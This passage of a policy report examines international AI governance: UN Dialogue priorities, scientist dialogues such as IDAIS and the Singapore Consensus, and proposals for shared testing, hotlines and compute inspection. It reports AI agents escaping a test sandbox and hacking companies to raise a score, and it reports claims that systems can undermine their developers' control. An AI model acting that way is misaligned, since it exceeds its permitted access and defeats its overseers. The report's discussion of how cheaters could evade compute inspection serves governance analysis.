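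The running order is weak evidence for that, because every cluster had a session and the UN Scientific Panel presented its warnings before the first one. Combining safety and compatible rules in one session may have mattered more, because delegates could spend much of it on technical standards and say little about what a frontier system might do.

The co-chairs proposed the four clusters in a draft note, which IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes, before more than 1,500 people and organisations sent written submissions. The same clusters appeared in the final programme that the United Nations (2026) announced in June, so the submissions could influence little beyond what people discussed under each heading.

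### What the consultation asked

The consultation form asked which of the resolution's seven subjects "reflect your priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". Respondents could choose up to four and did not have to rank them. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored well, as did AI's social and economic implications. ITU gives the order but no percentages, so the gap between first and second place could be large or only a few submissions.

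Respondents chose subjects without ranking them, so the "first" subject is presumably the one that the most respondents chose. If all ten members of a group choose capacity-building and nine also choose safety, capacity-building comes first, even if those nine care more about safety.

The phrase "active engagement by your entity" also encourages people to choose what they can work on, which may not be what they fear most. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, said in its submission that its selection reflected what it could contribute. A ministry with no one able to test an AI model might consider loss of control the worst danger and still leave safety to others.

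Choosing safety doesn't necessarily show concern about catastrophe either, because none of the seven subjects mentions frontier AI or extreme harm. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked the Dialogue to move beyond the "narrow focus" on safety at past summits and address harms that people already experience, especially in the global South. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026) wanted "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat", but she also wanted human control of AI and legal liability for harmful products. Someone with her views could easily choose safety and mean ordinary product safety.

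The split between governments and everyone else may partly reflect a split between richer and poorer countries. The G77, the main bloc of developing countries, has 134 members, about 69% of the UN's 193 states. If all of them put capacity-building first and all other countries put safety first, most governments would favor capacity-building. But national income probably doesn't explain all of the split. Aneja and Gupta note that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share, yet most groups outside government put safety first.

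### Should capacity or safety come first?

The main argument for putting capacity first is that a country can't apply rules without people and equipment. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine-made transcript of the final afternoon in Geneva, records Indonesia's communications minister calling for "capacity before compliance". India's representative said that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can participate meaningfully in governing AI.

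According to another United Nations transcript, from the safety session, 5G mobile networks covered 70% of people in Asia and the Pacific in 2025 but only 12% in Africa. Africa received 3% of the world's investment in data centres in 2024. Many African countries could be unable to comply with rules that depend on fast connections and specialist regulators.

Governments also have practical reasons to prefer capacity-building. It can bring money and equipment, and Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported a global fund for AI in their speeches. The UN also does this work already. A UNESCO official told the meeting that 66 UN bodies were running 623 capacity-building projects, though only 87 involved more than one body.

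People who put safety first reply that dangerous systems will spread before most countries are ready. Training regulators and building institutions take years, and AI-assisted attacks can reach even countries with weak defences. Germany's digital minister said that safety and security "cannot be added at the end". Aneja and Gupta go further and question whether wider use of a "brittle and risky technology" will help poorer countries or mainly the companies that sell it. A hospital that adopts AI before it learns to check the results could end up worse off.

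Safety and capacity-building overlap more than the consultation results suggest. A country that trains people to test models and respond to cyberattacks gains both. The two goals conflict when money is short, because a fund that buys data centres won't by itself make anyone safer. They also conflict when governments use a lack of capacity to justify delaying rules. That justification makes sense for a country with few specialists, but not for the United States or China, whose governments can call on plenty of engineers. A government can therefore accept "capacity before compliance" for poorer countries and still want strict duties for frontier developers now.

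### What the main powers said

The United States sent a senior White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke in the plenary, though Aneja and Gupta describe the country as absent from Geneva or at most on the margins. She said that people would get AI's benefits only through widespread adoption, which governments could encourage by using AI themselves and building public trust. On security, she wanted industry to be a "core partner" because companies, unlike governments, know what their systems can do. She argued that only voluntary cooperation was fast enough to keep up. She also hoped that other countries would adopt American AI technology, from chips to applications.

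China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with capacity-building as its focus, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, which was probably aimed at the United States. China talks about safeguards as well as access. Later that month, the chair of its AI conference in Shanghai called on countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

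The European Union gave the most attention to frontier AI. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, said it was reaching capabilities that had been unimaginable a few weeks earlier. He warned that AI can make power grids more efficient but can also help criminals damage them. He presented the EU's laws, which intervene only when a risk is too high, as experience other countries could use, and he wanted governance to be based on evidence from bodies such as the UN Scientific Panel. He also spent much of his speech on European supercomputers and an "AI-first approach" to the economy.

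The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered by Uruguay, calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The G77 wants permanent support for capacity-building, voluntary funding for it, a Dialogue that puts countries in touch with practical help, and better coordination among UN bodies. It accepts that safety, transparency and human oversight are essential, provided that poorer countries get help to put them into practice. Its members don't all have the same priorities. Singapore stressed how much is still unknown about AI risks, and Bahrain is exploring a study for a global treaty initiative on those risks.

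These speeches are a poor guide to what each government fears, because every speaker was addressing a forum where developing countries hold a majority. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an order that created a classified process to identify the most capable models and invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Ten days later, foreign access to two Anthropic models was suspended, which fits poorly with Strickland's offer to share the benefits of American AI. Experts at a forum that Tanner and colleagues describe said Chinese AI law covers misuse, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole, but they disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of human-level AI. The US and China thus seem to do more about frontier risk at home than their speeches in Geneva suggested. The EU postponed its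 own rules for high-risk AI by 16 months while recommending its approach to others.

### What did Geneva agree on?

Delegations from 163 countries took part in the Dialogue, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They did not negotiate a declaration. Instead, the co-chairs wrote a summary, which came out in September and which no government had to sign. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's technology office, gives the four areas where the co-chairs saw views coming together:

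- AI can do a great deal for development if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not just access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- People must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
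- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

The first two areas focus on capacity, and harm to children is the only specific harm in any of the four. None of them mentions loss of control, weapons or any other catastrophe. The word "safe" doesn't appear either, although safety had its own cluster. The closest link to that cluster is the phrase "interoperable approaches", meaning rules that work together across borders.

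Delegates did raise catastrophic risk, however. Romania's representative called for restraint "where the stakes are the gravest". In his closing speech, Estonia's ambassador repeated the UN Scientific Panel's warning about lagging safeguards. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaigners asked the co-chairs to put firm prohibitions in the summary, including one on AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

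Governments converge where few of them object, so a list of areas of convergence favours broad aims that everyone can support, such as better skills and safer children, over limits on particular countries or companies. A ban on some kinds of frontier AI would mainly restrict American and Chinese developers, and the United States held that security should rest on voluntary cooperation. It is therefore more accurate to say that governments have not agreed what to do about catastrophic risk than that they rejected the subject.

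### What governments must agree on next

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They have a harder task than their predecessors. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must lead talks in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally. The result will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that first promised the Dialogue.

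The Geneva summary needed only its two authors' approval, while common understandings need the agreement of governments. The first co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Governments could agree most easily on a text that includes all seven subjects from the resolution without ranking them, but it would give the UN little guidance on where to spend money or attention first.

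The change from consultation to negotiation also favours capacity-building. Companies, academics and campaigners could fill in the 2026 form, but only governments will negotiate the common understandings, so groups that put safety first will have to persuade governments to speak for them. Aneja and Gupta want formal ways for evidence from civil society to shape the Dialogue's priorities. They also suggest separating questions that need more debate from harms that researchers have already documented well, so that governments can set firm expectations for dealing with those harms. That would help with discrimination or abusive images, but less with frontier risks, where much of the evidence is new or disputed.

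Safety has some chance of moving up the agenda. The UN Scientific Panel published its brief on loss of control after the Geneva meeting, and its first full annual report will inform the talks in New York. Governments that want more attention to frontier AI could also ask for capacity-building to include model testing and incident response, which the G77 would have little reason to oppose.

They may not have many more opportunities. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after Geneva, but participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe pointed out that the General Assembly has so far mandated only the New York meeting.

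## What have unofficial meetings of experts agreed on?

Unofficial groups of experts have agreed on several limits for frontier AI, although the governments that met in Geneva agreed on none. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West signed a list of AI systems that nobody should build. By April 2026, they were asking for a legal agreement to test the most dangerous models before release. Neither statement is binding. The precedent for these unofficial, or "track two", meetings is the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons.

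### How Pugwash worked

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, and one of the crew died. The next year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met at Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village, and set up a small committee to organise more conferences (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, 2018).

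The committee chose the topics and the guests, and invited people as individuals. A Soviet physicist could therefore take an American idea seriously without committing Moscow to it. Participants argued in private, then published a statement of their main findings and recommendations. The committee sent the proceedings to heads of state, and participants relayed the arguments to any officials they knew at home.

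Some participants were freer than others to speak as individuals. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) notes that the Chinese government controlled its delegation. Some American members kept in close contact with the White House, partly because this gave them more credibility with foreign colleagues. Experts without such ties can speak more freely, but their governments have less reason to listen to them.

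### What did Pugwash achieve?

Gardels says in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that Pugwash influenced treaties on nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defence, as well as conventions on chemical and biological weapons. In a 1972 report, the head of the Soviet group claimed credit for six agreements, according to slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Italy. But Evangelista and colleagues point out that he was trying to justify continued government support, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

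Better evidence comes from people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 test ban and the 1972 missile treaty, some of whom directly credited Pugwash, according to a literature review summarised by Open Philanthropy, an American funder. Kraft and colleagues are more cautious. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may also have changed policy, but many of the records that could show this are still secret.

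The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the best-studied case. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against nuclear missiles. American scientists had concluded that such defences were dangerous because the other side would build more missiles to get through them. They also concluded that in a crisis each side would be tempted to strike first, since its defences would then only have to stop a weakened retaliation.

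Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, examines how this argument reached the Soviet Union. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was apparently very sceptical, but he was more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings with American scientists. Rani finds strong evidence that these contacts changed scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that the scientists then changed their government's. Rani considers it about equally likely that the scientists' arguments were crucial and that Soviet leaders gave up missile defences because their advisers thought the technology wouldn't work. The Americans brought the argument to the meetings rather than developing it there.

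Rani chose a famous success to see how much such meetings can achieve, so the case is weak evidence of what a typical meeting achieves. Even then, the treaty came 15 years after the first conference. On the same schedule, the AI dialogues that began in 2023 would lead to a treaty in 2038.

### Chinese and Western scientists on AI

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio and Yao, a Chinese computer scientist, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, brings scientists and policy specialists together for a few days to write and sign a joint statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate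 extreme risks* summarises the first four statements, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated international action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
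| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | An international body for AI safety authorities, and research funds eventually worth a third of AI research and development |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers | Mandatory safety tests, and limits that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Criminals and terrorists who use AI | Testing before release, and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material |

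If the later statements are right, developers have already crossed some of the limits proposed in Beijing. Sixteen months after that meeting, the Shanghai signatories said some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. In London they said some frontier systems could carry out hacking operations that used to take specialists weeks.

The London statement is more specific than most earlier ones. It predicts that groups with very few resources will gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, which people can check in April 2027. It calls for governments and developers to set capability thresholds at which developers must test a model and delay its release, and to put these thresholds in a legal compact "rather than voluntary commitments alone".

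It also concentrates on terrorists with AI-designed pathogens, a threat that the American and Chinese governments share and that either can oppose without restricting its own military. Another unofficial US–China dialogue had taken the same approach two months earlier. It led to the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), in which NTI, an American non-profit, and CACDA, a Chinese arms control association, call for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing biology.

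The English and Chinese versions of the London statement, which both appear in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), define the threat differently. The English original counts individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities as "non-state actors", while the official Chinese translation limits the term to actors that no government has authorised. A private company that hacks on a government's behalf could therefore be a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one. Neither definition covers a government's own hackers.

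### Two appeals to the United Nations

In May 2025 an expert panel reported on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. AGI means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The futurist Jerome Glenn chaired the panel, and its members included Bengio, Russell and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The panel wanted the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider a global observatory, a certification system, a framework convention and a UN agency.

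Three months later the General Assembly set up the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Governments had promised both in 2024, so neither resulted from the AGI panel's work.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on firm limits for AI by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, announced the call at the United Nations. It left the choice of limits to governments, so people who disagreed about what the limits should be could still sign it. The Geneva talks in July 2026 produced no such agreement.

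### What changed in the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus lists priorities for safety research. The Singaporean government organised conferences on it in April 2025 and May 2026, each with more than 100 participants. Officials from several countries took part as individuals, so the meetings were what diplomats call track 1.5 rather than purely track two.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft that a committee started before the meeting, using proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other research agendas. The committee sent the draft to all the participants, and after several rounds of comments, the writers kept the points on which people broadly agreed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updated the first edition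 in much the same way.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Organising committee | 8 people | 14 people, including the same 8 |
| Main research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| AI agents | Covered in the main text | Also a separate report with ten principles for managing their risks |

In 2025, societal resilience was the last part of the chapter on control. Casper and Mindermann say it became a separate area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. The second edition also puts more emphasis on models that anyone can download, which it estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Another new priority is how to check AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI systems. Both editions include research on loss of control.

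Casper and Mindermann also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. This limits what a research agenda can achieve, because a company that ignores today's safety methods may ignore better ones too.

### Why research is easier to agree on than limits

A list of research priorities doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything, and no inspectors are needed to enforce it. Participants who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that better tests would be useful. A limit on AI development, by contrast, restricts the leading developers most, and each has to trust that its rivals will obey it too.

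The lists of participants fit this explanation. The 2026 Singapore contributors include staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed the first four IDAIS statements, although the organisers may not have invited them.

Sharing research can benefit a company even when a rival shares nothing in return. Suppose a company spends 1 unit publishing a safety test, and the test prevents an accident at a rival that would have lost the company 2 units by damaging public trust. Publishing leaves the company 1 unit better off. But if the test also helps the rival improve its product and take 3 units of business from the company, the company ends up 2 units worse off.

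Both editions of the Singapore Consensus compare AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. Both editions suggest that AI developers could cooperate on risk evaluations, risk-management standards, thresholds for unacceptable danger and some ways to verify safety claims. Incident reports are also well suited to sharing, because a company can describe a failure without revealing how it trained the model.

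Other kinds of safety research are harder to share. A filter that removes dangerous biology from training data has little commercial value, but an attacker could use a detailed list of what it removes to learn what to look for. Research that makes AI agents more reliable is hard to share for commercial reasons. Casper and Mindermann say that doubts about reliability are holding back sales of agents, so a company that resolves them has a good reason to keep its methods to itself.

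### Who gets invited, and what do they sign?

Organisers choose who attends these meetings, so agreement among attendees isn't evidence of what AI experts in general think. For example, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. The meetings also leave out most of the world. IDAIS mainly brings together China and the West, and 13 countries is a small share of the UN's 193. The 2026 Singapore contributors include staff from government AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, but none from the American equivalent.

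These meetings also involve many of the same people. Of the 32 signatories in Shanghai, 21 had signed an earlier IDAIS statement, and three worked for the organiser. Eight of the 14 members of Singapore's 2026 committee had signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. A conclusion shared by IDAIS and the Singapore Consensus should therefore count as little more than one opinion.

But inviting the same people each time is good for persuasion. The Soviet delegation head seems to have changed his mind about missile defence only after repeated meetings with Americans he had come to know. Small, stable groups are a bad way to measure opinion, though, so it would help if their organisers stopped presenting the results as the view of "the world's leading scientists".

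Gardels, an adviser to the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, also goes too far in calling the participants "disinterested scientists". They included an Anthropic researcher and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, who both had a commercial interest in the result. Their presence was still useful, since companies would have to follow any rules.

Some of the wording is also vague enough that almost anyone could sign. The Beijing list, for example, opposes AI that can autonomously improve itself. Developers already use AI to write most of their new code, but any of them could say this isn't autonomous because people still approve the changes. The London text is less vague because it says what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, although it doesn't say where the threshold should be.

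### Did any of it reach an official text?

The closest parallels are in Chinese documents. The first IDAIS statement warned that future AI "may escape human control altogether", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre. The Chinese title of the 2025 statement includes "human control". A year later, the official statement from Shanghai's AI conference called for AI to remain "always" under human control, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). At the same conference, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for limits on AI.

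The scientists had opportunities to influence Chinese officials. IDAIS participants met senior officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that Hinton discussed the subject privately with officials in 2025. But "human control" is a common phrase that Chinese officials could have picked up from many places, including their own advisers.

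There is better evidence for slower influence. China set up an AI safety association, CnAISDA, as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks, and as an example of AI safety ideas spreading between political systems. Pugwash probably spread ideas about missile defence in a similar way. However, Carnegie thought it was too early to tell how much influence the association would have in China.

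The London statement gave the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate, and the next month the two governments said they would reopen official talks on AI safety, which had stopped in 2024. They may have been responding to events rather than to the statement. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) links the talks to the recent release of models with advanced hacking abilities, which had also alarmed the scientists in London. President Trump's order in June made testing voluntary, whereas the London signatories had wanted it to be a legal duty.

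## What coordination mechanisms have been proposed, and how would they work?

The scientists who met in London in April 2026 wanted governments to make developers test dangerous models before release. Writing those tests, running them and stopping models that fail would require a coordination mechanism, a standing arrangement by which states, companies or experts align their conduct. In 2023 the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the proposals for AI and grouped them by function, from building scientific agreement to enforcing limits and sharing benefits. Scientific panels already work to build scientific agreement. By December 2026 some governments were also sharing test methods, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and rival groups of countries were offering access to AI. Nobody was inspecting data centres or enforcing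 an international limit on frontier AI.

### Shared tests

Two laboratories can give the same model the same task and reach opposite conclusions because they allow it different numbers of attempts. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will probably report a failure, while a tester who allows ten has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. In shared testing, countries agree on such test conditions in advance so that they can use each other's results. Seventeen countries made a similar agreement on units of length and weight when they signed the Metre Convention in 1875.

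The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union (UK AISI, 2026). The members founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains that they dropped "safety" from the name around a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and that Britain became the coordinator. In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), its first guidance under the new name that testers can follow step by step, which starts with deciding what a test is for.

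The institutes need skilled staff and, above all, access to models. Tanner and colleagues note that the American institute, CAISI, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the network cannot stop a developer from releasing a model that fails every test. National interests also hinder the network. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, says that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in it.

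Shared tests are still worth having, because stricter mechanisms depend on them. A treaty can't ban models above some level of danger if its members measure danger differently. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises a February meeting where diplomats and experts identified the lack of common definitions of harm, safety thresholds and test methods as a major gap.

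China is the largest absentee from the network. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy launched its own scheme for pooling tests and invited organisations from around the world to join. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, in which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. Chinese developers have since begun to use outside testers. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for frontier risks, and DeepSeek paid an outside group to examine whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. If those testers used the network's methods, American and Chinese results would be comparable even without an agreement between the two governments.

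Companies could also test one another's models. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them.

### Incident reports and hotlines

An AI accident can look like an attack. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI agents trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test escaped from a locked test environment and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American computers and had no quick way to tell whether it was a runaway test or a spying operation.

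Governments have dealt with similar problems in two ways. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, they agreed on a convention requiring countries to warn others about a release of radiation that could cross their borders. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was meant to let leaders explain themselves in a crisis before either side retaliated. Both systems need a named contact on each side. A warning system also needs an agreed trigger, a deadline, and a list of what each message must contain.

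After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China said they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese one calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would trigger a notification or what the notification would contain. A few days before the summit, officials had discussed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. That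 threshold would probably exclude the near misses that engineers learn most from.

According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two countries' trade negotiators have done most of the coordinating for the AI talks because they already meet often. This arrangement is practical, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the safety talks too.

A government could use a hotline to lie, describing a cyberattack it had ordered as a test that went wrong. But the caller can send evidence with the explanation, such as the addresses the agents used and the time engineers shut them down. The other side can check these details against its own records and block the same route. This only works if companies quickly report incidents to their own government, so each country needs a domestic reporting law before the hotline is much use.

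The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump told reporters they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke. China's official account had one line about coordinating and keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding is broader than the 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi about human control of nuclear weapons, but "major" is undefined and nobody has proposed a way to check compliance. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

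### Inspectors on the nuclear model

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the most powerful AI projects might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the idea the next month. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors count it, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. If their findings don't match a country's declaration, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council.

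An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would count chips and computing power instead of uranium. States would have to register large data centres, pass laws that let inspectors in, and pay for the staff. Companies would have to open their buildings and some of their records to inspectors.

The IAEA is a poor model for deciding which countries to inspect. Its full system applies to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited inspections of civilian sites. An AI agency with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China, which have about 90% of the leading computing power. A better precedent is the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their medium-range missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet and then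 Russian inspectors watched one in Utah. Two rivals can therefore tolerate inspectors at sensitive sites if each gets the same access to the other.

No government was negotiating an AI inspection agency in late 2026. Trump warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

### What could inspectors see of a training run?

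A hypothetical treaty might forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless all the members agree. A chip like NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. A training run at the treaty's limit would therefore take one chip 10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴), or 2.5 trillion seconds, which is about 29 million days. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site would need about 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station.

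A large AI data center would be hard to keep secret. Satellites can photograph its construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and measure some of its heat. Grid operators know who buys the electricity. The few companies that make advanced chips could give inspectors serial numbers and delivery addresses. Inspectors could then count the chips in each building and would notice if a large batch was missing.

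Inspectors could count a site's chips and measure its power to estimate the most computing it could have done, but this wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. They could also look at the cables, because training one huge model usually needs very fast links between all the chips, and ask for a record of what the chips did. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save snapshots of a model during training so that inspectors can repeat parts of the work and compare the results. If a developer faked 50 parts of a 1,000-part record, inspectors who repeated 60 parts at random would have about a 95% chance of finding a fake, using 6% of the computing of the original run. They would then add up the recorded work and compare it with what the chips could have done to check for unrecorded work, much as nuclear inspectors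 look for missing uranium.

A developer who wanted to cheat would have several options. The table shows what each does to the run in the example.

| Method | Chips | Days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, no concealment | 290,000 | 100 | 400 MW |
| A slower run | 72,000 | 400 | 100 MW |
| Ten linked sites | 29,000 at each | 100 | 40 MW at each |
| Waiting two years for better methods | 32,000 | 100 | 45 MW |

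The last row assumes that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, so after two years a developer needs only a ninth as much. The treaty would allow that run, even though the model would be as capable as the one it was meant to prevent. Newer chips also do more work for each unit of power. The members would have to lower the limit regularly and would probably argue about it each time.

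Inspectors who watched only large training runs would also miss anything that doesn't require one. A developer can improve a finished model with further training or let it work for longer on each problem, and both can look like ordinary use of a data centre. Someone could also steal a finished model, or download a published one and remove its safeguards.

### Is AI harder to inspect than uranium?

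In some ways AI is easier to inspect than nuclear material. A bomb takes only a few kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA's detection target is 8 kilograms, which a person could carry. The illegal run in the example needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for months. Chips also go out of date within a few years, while plutonium remains usable for far longer. A stock of chips hidden in 2026 would therefore become less useful every year.

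A trained model is much harder to control, though. Inspectors can recover stolen plutonium, but a copied model may be on any number of computers by the time anyone notices. Nuclear material is also easier to track because it gives off radiation and has few civilian uses, whereas millions of advanced chips do harmless work. If the world had 10 million chips and inspectors lost track of 1%, those 100,000 could finish the run in the example in under ten months. The danger of a kilogram of plutonium doesn't change from year to year, but a training run of a size that was safe last year may not be safe after researchers find a better method.

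Export controls already create some of the records that inspectors would need. AsiaOne reports that China can buy NVIDIA's H200 chip only under an American licence, and in November the United States also restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. But Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry. As that industry grows, American sales records will cover fewer of the chips in China, so the case for a joint register is stronger now than it may be in five years. A limit on the largest training runs could be enforced for a while if both countries admitted inspectors, but it would mainly gain time, and neither country has offered to admit them.

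### A CERN for AI

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them could afford a leading accelerator alone. Its members pay according to their national income, share the machines and publish the results. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" come in two versions. In the modest version, countries would pool computers and researchers to study safety or to build models for science and public services. The ambitious version would end the race between AI developers by making the joint laboratory the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI.

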